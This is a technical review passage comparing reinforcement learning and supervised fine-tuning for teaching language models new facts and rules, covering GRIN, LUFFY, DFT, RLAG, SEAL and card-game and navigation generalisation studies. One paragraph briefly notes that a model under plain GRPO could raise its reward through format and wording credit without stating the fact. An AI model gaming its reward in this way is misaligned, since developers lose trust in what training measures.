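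Calderon and colleagues tested which facts models have encoded and found that recall is weakest for obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. But it could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the rare pages, against 84.6 per cent from the popular ones. In models like this, the facts that RL could help with are mostly obscure. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare pages and 11.3 for the popular ones. They also found that models became more consistent when they reasoned, so the gain did not come from trying a wider range of answers.

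A model can recognise a fact even when sampling never reveals it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who published a record or married a certain person, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. One kind of score used the probabilities the model gave to its words. Another came from a linear classifier, trained on other questions, that reads the model's internal activations. Knowledge measured with the classifier was 40 per cent higher on average than with the probabilities, though the difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama.

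In 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the researchers added the correct answer by hand. In 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked this added answer above every wrong one. The activations thus contained enough information to pick out an answer the model almost never produces. Part of this result may reflect general plausibility, since a classifier could learn which names look right for a record label or a spouse even if the model stored no link between the name and the subject of the question. But if even some of these facts are stored, ordinary RL would rarely reinforce them, because it can only reward answers the model produces.

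### Whether reward adds facts

Yang, Zang and colleagues conclude that RL makes stored facts easier to recall but does not add new ones. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

A correct answer with a probability above 2.3 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 128 samples, so its absence puts an upper limit on its probability. Below that limit, the test can't distinguish a fact the model holds but states only once in 500 attempts from one it doesn't hold. *Inside-Out* shows that even 1,000 samples may not be enough. So when an RL-trained model gives an answer that never appeared in 128 earlier samples, the training may have added the fact, or the model may already have held it.

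Finding the right answer among many samples is just as ambiguous. A model that guesses a person's birthday at random, with every date equally likely, has a 50 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. For a question with only a few plausible answers, such as a person's profession, it would almost certainly succeed. The gap nearly disappears at 256 samples, which fits the view that the facts were stored, but lucky guesses would also help to narrow it.

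The separation of training and test questions is much stronger evidence. A model can't learn an arbitrary fact from rewards for other facts, so a gain on new questions has to come from something already in its weights. Without learning any new fact about the person in the question, the model could recall more of what it knows, make better guesses, such as a more sensible nationality for an unfamiliar name, or give answers in a form that the judge accepts.

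But the same separation means that the test can't show whether RL added any of the facts in the training questions. Over eight passes, a model could have guessed some answers it had never stored, been rewarded for them and retained them, as in the experiment with random numbers. Testing this would require rewarding a model for correct answers about invented people such as Vance, then asking about the same people in new words. The model's own guesses might be enough for it to learn a year or a nationality, but a name it would never guess has to be supplied from outside, for instance as an extra rollout in the group.

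## Teaching new facts with a reward and a supplied answer

Hou, An and colleagues built Golden-GRPO, an algorithm that adds a supplied answer to the rollout group. It is the last stage of their training process, Golden-GRPO Injection (GRIN). They report that GRIN roughly matches the best supervised method on simple recall of new facts and does much better on questions that combine facts or require inference. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether RL teaches new facts better than SFT does.

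### The three stages of GRIN

GRIN begins with ordinary SFT. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B in the main experiments, generates question-and-answer pairs from each document, one sentence at a time. Each pair covers a single fact. The model then trains on these pairs for five passes.

In the second stage, the same model writes more varied questions, which can cover several facts or connect different sentences, unlike those in the first stage. Its prompt contains a whole document followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model continues with something a user might ask. It then writes a "golden answer" with the document still in the prompt. In one example, an altered document gives Apple's ticker symbol on the New York Stock Exchange as APL, and the model writes a question asking for the symbol. The golden answer first states that Apple is a public company listed on that exchange,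 then gives APL between two tags as the final answer.

The third stage is RL on these questions without the documents. The model writes eight rollouts for each question, and the golden answer is added as a ninth. A response gets 0.5 for the right format, up to 0.5 for overlap with the wording of the golden answer, and 1 for containing a keyword from it. A response with more than one final answer loses 0.25.

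Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. The eight rollouts contribute to the objective through the usual clipped GRPO term. For the golden answer $a^\star$, with advantage $A^\star$, the objective contains

$$A^\star\sum_t \log P_\theta(a^\star_t\mid x,a^\star_1,\dots,a^\star_{t-1}),$$

which is the SFT objective for one answer multiplied by its advantage.

Suppose every response has the right format and, for simplicity, a wrong answer earns nothing for its wording. The golden answer then earns 2 and a wrong rollout earns 0.5. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the golden answer has an advantage of 1.33 and each rollout has −0.17. If four are right, those four and the golden answer each have an advantage of 0.67, and the four wrong ones each have −0.83. Once all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that question. The golden answer's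 advantage is therefore largest while the model doesn't know the fact, and it disappears when the model states the fact reliably.

Hou, An and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they expect the division to weaken this pull when the rollouts fail. With these rewards, however, it would strengthen the pull. In the first case the standard deviation is 0.47, so dividing by it would raise the golden answer's advantage from 1.33 to 2.83.

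### Why an unlikely answer gets almost no pull

An earlier method, LUFFY, also adds an outside answer to the group. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, designed it for mathematics, combining seven of the model's own rollouts with one worked solution from DeepSeek-R1. It keeps GRPO's probability ratio but, for the outside solution, sets the probability under the model that wrote it to 1, so each token contributes $A^\star P_\theta$ to the basic version of the objective. The gradient of that contribution is

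$$\nabla_\theta\big(A^\star P_\theta\big)=A^\star P_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta .$$

The supervised term in Golden-GRPO gives the gradient $A^\star\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, which has the same direction as the gradient in the basic version of LUFFY but isn't multiplied by $P_\theta$. If the model gives the supplied answer, "2008", a probability of 0.001, basic LUFFY's gradient towards it is a thousandth the size of Golden-GRPO's. Basic LUFFY therefore shares plain RL's weakness with unlikely answers, even though the developer has supplied the correct one. The wrong rollouts keep their full negative advantages, so the model can learn to avoid its old guesses without learning the fact.

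Yan and colleagues saw a related problem in mathematics, where training reinforced the parts of the outside solution that were already likely under the model and had little effect on the rest. They replaced $P_\theta$ in the objective with $P_\theta/(P_\theta+0.1)$, which reinforces unlikely tokens more strongly. The table compares how strongly each version raises the network's score for the correct token when the advantage is 1.

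| Probability of the token | Supervised term, $1-P$ | Basic ratio, $P(1-P)$ | LUFFY, $0.1P(1-P)/(P+0.1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |

Hou, An and colleagues leave LUFFY's correction out of their analysis. That correction makes the gradient on very unlikely tokens about ten times stronger, but for a token with a probability of 0.001, the gradient is still only a hundredth of what supervised fine-tuning gives.

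### The same factor in dynamic fine-tuning

The factor $P_\theta$ can also enter SFT, where no rollouts are involved. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, started from the observation that the SFT gradient for a target answer $y^\star$ can take the form of an RL gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^\star\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

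The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ equals 1 if the model reproduces the target exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT can therefore be read as RL in which the reward for an exact copy is divided by the model's probability of producing it. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to this division, because it makes the updates very large for unlikely targets. To correct this, they propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. This cancels the division and leaves the gradient $P_\theta\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, so DFT has the weights in the "basic ratio" column.

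In mathematics, DFT worked much better than SFT. Training on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 15.9 per cent to 31.6 with DFT, but only to 18.0 with SFT. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. Even in mathematics, DFT failed when Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by the probability of its whole text. That probability is tiny for a long solution, and the average score was 15.8 per cent, almost the same as before training.

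*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with an objective equivalent to DFT on three kinds of material, to test how the result depends on the model's prior knowledge. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned the tokens of mathematical solutions an average probability of 0.81. The figure was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles in an unfamiliar text format. The DFT objective clearly outperformed SFT in mathematics and roughly tied with it in medicine. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2 per cent of the time after SFT and never after training with the DFT objective.

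They also trained with the ordinary SFT loss but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2. In mathematics this did about as well as DFT, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scoring 38.2 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent under DFT. The benefit seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens. Many of these may affect only the wording of a worked solution, but in a sentence about an unknown person they state the facts being taught.

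On medical exam questions, whether SFT or DFT did better depended on the amount of data. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, which scored 31.4 per cent before training. With 10,000 questions, SFT reached 33.4 per cent and DFT fell to 29.2, but with 100,000, DFT reached 38.1 and SFT 35.7. Adding a KL penalty to DFT gave 42.0 per cent with the smaller set and 40.0 with the larger. If the model trained with the penalty had mainly been learning facts from the questions, ten times as many should have helped, so its gain more likely came from better recall or familiarity with the exam format.

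### Results on BLANK and COUNTER

Hou, An and colleagues tested GRIN on their two benchmarks, BLANK for new facts and COUNTER for facts that contradict the model's beliefs. BLANK has 776 documents. To make COUNTER, they had Qwen3-4B write a page about each subject, so that the starting text contained the model's beliefs, including its mistakes. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to alter the facts. Both benchmarks have three types of question.

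| Question type | BLANK example | COUNTER example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | "What is the nationality of Aurelius Vance?" Canadian | "What is the sequel to Voidwalker?" *Resident Evil Village* |
| Several facts | "What is the nationality and profession of Aurelius Vance?" Canadian; marine biologist | "What is the sequel to Voidwalker and who produced it?" *Resident Evil Village*; Aetheris Studios |
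| Inference | "How old was Vance when he became director of the institute?" 46 | "How many years after its predecessor was Village released?" 5 |

In the last example, a model that still relied on the real release dates, 2017 and 2021, would answer 4.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last column is the share of COUNTER's single-fact questions on which the old fact appeared in at least one of five answers, so lower is better. PIT is the pre-instruction-tuning method of Jiang and colleagues. Self-Tuning extends PIT with training material the model generates itself, and Autonomous Learning adds preference training to supervised training. In the three rows that begin "GRIN with", another method replaces Golden-GRPO in the third stage.

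| Method | BLANK, single | BLANK, several | BLANK, inference | COUNTER, single | COUNTER, several | COUNTER, inference | Old fact returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.43 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 4.16 | 89.92 |
| No training, source page in prompt | 76.54 | 34.81 | 36.61 | 84.08 | 43.12 | 45.43 | 2.52 |
| No training, retrieval | 69.50 | 11.26 | 39.34 | 70.79 | 7.34 | 37.67 | 8.93 |
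| PIT | 28.45 | 0.68 | 4.37 | 22.79 | 4.59 | 20.22 | 46.96 |
| Autonomous Learning | 43.40 | 2.05 | 6.56 | 23.83 | 1.83 | 21.05 | 37.57 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.54 | 11.43 | 7.10 | 35.05 | 8.26 | 30.47 | 38.14 |
| GRIN with SFT | 27.57 | 5.46 | 9.29 | 36.43 | 0.92 | 20.78 | 39.63 |
| GRIN with plain GRPO | 5.28 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 23.02 | 3.67 | 15.79 | 24.86 |
| GRIN with LUFFY | 35.19 | 9.56 | 16.39 | 34.71 | 25.69 | 28.53 | 31.96 |
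| GRIN | 52.49 | 21.16 | 31.69 | 54.64 | 34.37 | 42.38 | 24.05 |

Two of these figures are probably misprints, though the differences are too small to matter. The published averages are consistent with 11.26 for Self-Tuning on several facts in BLANK, which also appears in the paper's text, and 33.94 for GRIN on several facts in COUNTER.

On BLANK, GRIN and Self-Tuning recall single facts about equally well, but GRIN correctly answers more than four times as many inference questions. Its inference score is close to that of untrained Qwen3-4B with the source page in the prompt, but that score is low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a larger model, got 95.2 per cent of the inference questions right with the documents. Retrieval beat GRIN on single facts in both benchmarks and on inference in BLANK, but did worse on questions about several facts, which often require it to find several passages.

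BLANK's facts are not new to every model. Without any documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 34.4 per cent of the inference questions, more than GRIN did after training. Many of the facts must therefore be public or easy to guess, and Qwen3-4B may already have encoded some of them.

GRIN's lead was much smaller on Llama 3.2 3B, which was tested only on COUNTER. GRIN scored 42.4 per cent on single facts against Self-Tuning's 39.6, 11.0 against 8.3 on several facts, and 38.0 against 33.8 on inference. The model gave the old fact slightly more often with GRIN, at 27.7 per cent against 27.4. Judging from the percentages, COUNTER has 873 questions about single facts, 109 about several facts and 361 on inference. With that many questions, each of these differences could be due to chance.

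### Whether the method or the data explains the gap

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, the model in the "GRIN with SFT" row went through the same first stage as GRIN and then trained by SFT on the same second-stage questions and golden answers. It did far worse than GRIN, and Hou, An and colleagues conclude that the training method, not the data, is the obstacle to generalisation.

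The published example of a golden answer recalls relevant facts before giving its final answer, which should help with questions that combine facts. If the other golden answers have the same form, the SFT model in this control also practised recalling facts first, so that practice alone can't explain the difference in results. The comparison with Self-Tuning doesn't rule out this explanation, because Self-Tuning used different training data. Hou, An and colleagues don't report whether they prompted all the models to recall facts first when testing them.

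But the SFT model also recalled only about half as many single facts on BLANK as GRIN did, which alone would lower its other scores. If a question needs two facts and a model recalls each independently, then at the single-fact rates in the table the SFT model would recall both 7.6 per cent of the time and GRIN 27.6 per cent. Their actual scores on inference were close to this, at 9.3 and 31.7 per cent. For an equal mix of questions about two, three and four facts, the same calculation gives 3.4 and 16.5 per cent, against actual scores of 5.5 and 21.2. So on BLANK, GRIN's advantage over SFT on the same data looks mostly like better recall, with little sign that it uses the recalled facts better. COUNTER's questions about several facts are an exception, because the calculation gives 6.6 per cent for the SFT model, but it answered only one question in 109.

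Self-Tuning shows the opposite pattern on BLANK. Given how often it recalls a single fact, it should get two facts right 29.7 per cent of the time, but it scored 7.1 on inference. This is a real failure to use known facts, but the comparison changes the data, and perhaps the answer format, as well as the training method.

The SFT model may have recalled so little because the second round of SFT taught it few facts or because it made the model forget earlier ones. Hou, An and colleagues give no scores for the model after the first stage alone, so we can't tell which. The SFT model also trained on second-stage questions chosen for RL. Hou, An and colleagues write that they favoured coverage over quality in these questions, and that noisy questions that would mislead SFT could still be useful for RL. Golden-GRPO also used a very strong KL penalty, with a coefficient of 5 where 0.01 to 0.1 is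 typical. Kaplan and colleagues found that a KL penalty greatly reduces forgetting in SFT, so a fair comparison would give the SFT model one as well.

More training did not close the gap on COUNTER. Hou, An and colleagues continued the supervised baselines to 50 passes, but their average accuracy levelled off after about 15, well below GRIN's. On BLANK, GRIN answered 58 of the 183 inference questions correctly and the SFT model answered 17, a difference too large to come from the choice of questions. However, the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for any method, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between training runs.

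The other two replacements are better evidence of what RL contributes. With plain GRPO, the model averaged 1.83 per cent on BLANK, below the untrained model's 4.33. Hou, An and colleagues attribute this to a lack of learning signal, but that would have left the model as it was after the first stage. The reward also gives credit for format and overlapping words, so wrong answers could receive different rewards, and the model could learn to increase its reward without stating the fact. The last column of the table also needs careful interpretation. Old facts reappeared almost as rarely with plain GRPO as with GRIN, although accuracy was much lower, because a model can replace an old fact with a new mistake.

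LUFFY did better than SFT on most of the tests, even though its updates raise the probability of unlikely tokens less strongly. This is some evidence that learning from the model's own rollouts helps. It also suggests that many of the facts were no longer very unlikely by the third stage, because the first stage had already taught them by SFT. If so, the vanishing factor can explain only part of the difference between LUFFY and Golden-GRPO.

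Golden-GRPO combines SFT and RL. Its first stage is SFT, and in its third stage the supervised term dominates whenever all the rollouts fail. The model therefore learns an unknown name or date almost entirely through supervised learning. RL adds a weight on the golden answers that falls as the model improves, reinforces correct answers in the model's own words, and makes its wrong answers less likely. The reward doesn't independently check the facts, because it compares each rollout with an answer that the model wrote earlier. If that answer misreads the document, both the supervised and RL terms teach the mistake. To isolate the value of the rollouts, one could train on the golden answers alone, with the same falling weight and KL penalty.

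### Reinforcement learning from augmented generation

Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models*, combine document training with a preference between two answers. Their method, reinforcement learning from augmented generation (RLAG), uses multiple-choice questions. The model picks the most probable option twice, once with relevant passages in its prompt and once without them. If $Z$ is the set of passages, $y_w$ the answer with them and $y_l$ the answer without, training maximises

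$$\log\sigma\left(\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{\beta_z}{|z|}\log P_\theta(z)+\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x,Z)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

apart from limits on the second and third terms. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $|z|$ is the length of a passage, and $\beta_z$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The first term is next-token prediction on the passages. The second makes the model surer of its answer when it has them, and the third makes its unaided answer less likely. If the two answers are the same, only the first term remains active.

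Nie and colleagues call these terms rewards. The reward for a text is the probability the model assigns to it, and no grader scores the answers. They also state that the two answer terms guide the training but do not themselves put knowledge into the weights. As in GRIN, the model learns the facts through ordinary supervised prediction.

The gains on new facts were large. The table shows percentage accuracy on 162 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

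| Model | Before training | Documents | SFT | Documents, then SFT | RLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 27.2 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5 | 22.8 | 25.9 | 27.2 | 37.0 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, RLAG took eight hours of GPU time and the best supervised method took one. The document training used the original text, about 51,500 tokens, without the rewriting that makes such training effective. The formulas for the supervised baselines also lack the logarithm, which is probably a misprint. If the code used those formulas, though, the baselines had the same vanishing factor as DFT and could hardly have learned facts to which the model gave low probability.

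RLAG helped less on established subjects. On medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.8 per cent with RLAG and 33.3 per cent with training on documents followed by SFT. When Nie and colleagues used the official answer as $y_w$ in place of the model's own choice, the medical score fell to 31.0 per cent. The share of questions that the model both answered correctly and explained acceptably fell from 32.4 to 4.2 per cent. They ran each variant only once, but the drop in correct answers with acceptable explanations is too large to dismiss.

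### Using reward to choose the training text

SEAL, which Tang and colleagues compared with their own method, uses reward to improve the text a model learns from. In the original experiments (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025), the model listed a passage's implications, and the reward was the closed-book accuracy of a copy trained on that list.

Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO and PPO for this purpose but found them unstable, so they used a simpler procedure. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five texts for each of 50 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the text for each passage that had produced the best copy of the model. SEAL's reinforcement learning is therefore SFT on selected samples, much like rejection fine-tuning.

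Before training on the passages, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7 per cent of questions about SQuAD passages it had not seen during RL. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5 per cent. Adding implications of the passage to the training text raised it further, to 39.7 per cent when the model wrote them before RL, 46.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote them, and 47.0 when the model wrote them after RL. When the model had to learn 200 passages together, it scored 41.0 per cent with the implications it wrote before RL, 39.4 with GPT-4.1's, and 43.8 with those it wrote after RL.

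Changing the instruction could improve accuracy as much as RL. The next table shows accuracy after training on one passage, before RL and after two rounds of RL.

| Instruction for writing the text | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
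| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list or for several rewrites without RL gave better results than using the basic instruction with RL. RL improved the results for every instruction, though by only 2.5 points for the long list. Each round of RL required 750 separate fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two H100 processors.

SEAL's model learns from the reward how to write useful study material, a skill that carries over to new passages. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) separates skills from facts more fully by treating a skill learned with RL as a vector. A developer extracts the vector using a subject that has both documents and examples of solved tasks, then adds it to a model that has only the documents of another subject.

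## Rules and skills when the instructions change

The claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from experiments on rules, not facts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks under one set of instructions and tested it under another. A model can fail such a test because it ignores the new instructions, or because it tries to follow them but lacks the skill. Later studies disagree mainly about how much of SFT's failure was due to each cause.

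### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. The prompt states the values of the jack, queen and king, which all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contains at least one of these cards, so the model has to calculate with card values that did not appear in training.

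Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, work through the hand ace, 3, king, 6 under both rules. In training the king counts as 10, so one solution is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. In the test it counts as 13, so the same formula would give 33, but (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 makes 24. A model that still counts the king as 10 will write the first formula and fail. Chu and colleagues show a different mistake on the same hand, where the model correctly lists the king as 13 but then offers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34.

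The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real street views. The model follows route directions such as "First, turn right to face north" and chooses one action at a time. In training it names each turn by compass direction ("north" in this example), and in the test it uses "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" instead. The actions for moving forward and stopping have the same names in both. Following the new rule takes almost no new skill in this example, because the route direction already contains both "right" and "north".

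Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The SFT data consisted of correct answers. In RL on the card game, the model had up to five attempts at each hand and received a message from the checker after each failure. A correct formula earned 5 points, a legal formula with the wrong result lost 1, and a formula with numbers not in the hand lost 2. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two rows are for tests in which only the images changed and the rule stayed the same.

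| Test | After the first round of SFT | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new names for turns | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new names for turns | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits after training on black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, other cities after training on New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

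RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, but some of the differences are small. Jin, Luan and colleagues tested the card game on 234 hands. If Chu and colleagues used as many, RL's gain on the text version is eight hands, which could be chance, and SFT's loss is nineteen. RL's gain also depended on how many attempts the model had at each hand. With the same computation, the gain under the changed rules was 5.99 points with ten attempts and 0.48 with one. On the 18 routes in other cities, RL raised the number completed from three to fourteen, and SFT lowered it to two.

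The drop in the navigation score from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent may come from a single kind of error. An episode ends after two failed attempts at the same point, and the published routes all begin with a turn. A model that keeps answering "north" therefore fails immediately and never reaches the steps it could still get right. All the navigation scores under new names are shares of correct steps, but a route succeeds only if every step is right. With images, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of the routes under the new names.

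### Why RL started from an SFT model

Chu and colleagues also tried RL on the original Llama model, without the first round of SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured responses. In one example it started a Python program to try all combinations of the cards instead of giving a formula. The checker could find no answer to reward, so RL had nothing to reinforce. The same problem arises when a model never states the fact it is meant to learn. The first round of SFT taught the model the answer format, so the experiment compares more SFT with RL after SFT and provides little evidence about RL alone.

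Too much SFT also prevented RL from working. Once a navigation model's accuracy under the new names had fallen below 1 per cent, RL could not restore it. That model still answered "northwest" when told to choose between left and right.

The outcome thus depends on when SFT stops. An earlier paper on the card game, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), measured accuracy under the new card values at several points in training.

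| Model | Best point early in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

RL recovered most of what SFT had lost but did not exceed SFT's early peak. For Qwen, the total change is only six hands out of 234, so only the Llama result provides much evidence. The researchers also found each peak using the changed-rule test itself, which favours SFT because the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. A developer without that test would not know when to stop training, since the loss on ordinary test hands keeps falling after the peak.

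In their later paper, Jin, Luan and colleagues ran GRPO from sixteen checkpoints from Qwen's SFT. RL improved accuracy under the new values when it started from checkpoints 400 to 1,100, but reduced accuracy when it started from any later checkpoint, in one case from 17.95 to 8.55 per cent. RL on a single rule can therefore also make a model worse at following another.

They also looked at why changed-rule accuracy rises before it falls. After about 50 checkpoints, Llama had learned the answer format and was already getting worse at reading the face cards by the new rule. But its arithmetic was improving, so when it did read the cards correctly, it found a formula more often. The accuracy score combines both effects, and until checkpoint 140 the improvement in arithmetic was large enough to raise it even though Llama was following the new rule less often.

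### A prompt that never varies

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that this decline comes from the training prompts. If every prompt contains the same instruction $c_0$, and $x$ is the hand of cards or the state of the puzzle, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid c_0,x)\big].$$

Training includes no other instruction, so a model can reach the same loss by using the sentence "K counts as 10" or by learning to treat K as 10 without it. Nothing in training favours using the sentence. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a fixed sentence order let models rely on details that a later question would not supply. Here, a fixed instruction lets the model ignore a sentence that it will need when the instruction changes.

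To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt gave these commands new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT, both models scored zero under the new names. Early in training, most of their answers had used the names in the prompt, but this share then fell rapidly.

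The researchers then kept the new instruction in the prompt but scored the answers by the old rule. Qwen solved 93 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90 per cent, close to their scores with the original prompt. The models had kept the skill and were ignoring the instruction. The same was true of Llama in the card game, where it scored 68 per cent by the old rule and 71 per cent on ordinary hands. But Qwen scored only 1 per cent in that game, so ignoring the instruction can't explain its failures there.

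If a model's output does not depend on its instruction, rewording the instruction should not change the output. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, then tested them with paraphrases of it. SFT reduced the variation in scores across paraphrases by 54 to 71 per cent in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but made no clear difference in the 8-billion model. Choi's paraphrases all keep the meaning, so the reduction does not show whether the models learned the task better or stopped using the instruction. Distinguishing the two would require testing the models with instructions that have a different meaning.

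RL with a fixed prompt has the same gap in its objective, since the expected reward also depends only on answers given under $c_0$. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that agents trained with RL did much worse when the prompt had a new form. If RL preserves instruction-following better than SFT, the reason must be how it changes the model. RL may reinforce answers the model reached by using the instruction, while SFT trains the model to produce a supplied answer, whether or not it uses the instruction to do so.

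### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If the fixed prompt causes the failure, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the four Sokoban commands with random words in each training example and stated their meaning in the prompt. In the card game they used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for the three face cards. They trained some models on final answers only and others on demonstrations that included a chain of thought. The tables give success rates in per cent, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it. The RL models had ten steps of SFT on the chain-of-thought demonstrations before GRPO.

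| Card game | Training rule | All face cards 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 70 / 72 | 9 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 93 | 85 / 83 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
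| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 90 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 87 / 83 | 82 / 72 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

| Sokoban | Training puzzles | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 |
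| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 53 / 47 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 74 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 34 / 18 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 |

Training on varied prompts fixed the failures caused by ignoring the instruction. Sokoban scores under new command names rose from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent, with no change to the loss and no written reasoning. Card-game scores also rose sharply when face cards were worth 5 or 7. Penalties that kept the model close to its starting point helped less and often lowered accuracy on the training task.

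But when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the values Chu and colleagues had tested, models trained only on answers got no more than 7 per cent of hands right, even with varied prompts. This may be because the models had memorised formulas. There are only 715 possible sets of four numbers between 1 and 10, and the training data contained 10,000 hands, so a model could learn a formula for each solvable set. Those formulas still work when face cards are worth 5 or 7, because the hand is still one of those sets. With a 12 or a 17 in the hand, the model has to search for a formula, and training on answers alone gave it no practice in searching.

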